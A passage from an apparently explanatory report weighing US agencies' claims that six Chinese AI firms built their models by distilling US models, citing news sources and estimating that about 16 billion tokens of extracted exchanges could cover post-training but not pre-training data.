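The two sides also disagree about how large a role distillation plays. The US agencies describe it as the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Kratsios himself said the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

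If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained roughly 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, nearly four times the size of DeepSeek's instruction-tuning set but only about 0.1% of V3-Base's pre-training text. Distillation on this scale could supply most of a model's post-training data but could not replace pre-training. Token count is only a rough guide to influence, however, since Du and colleagues greatly improved a large base model with just 20 solutions.
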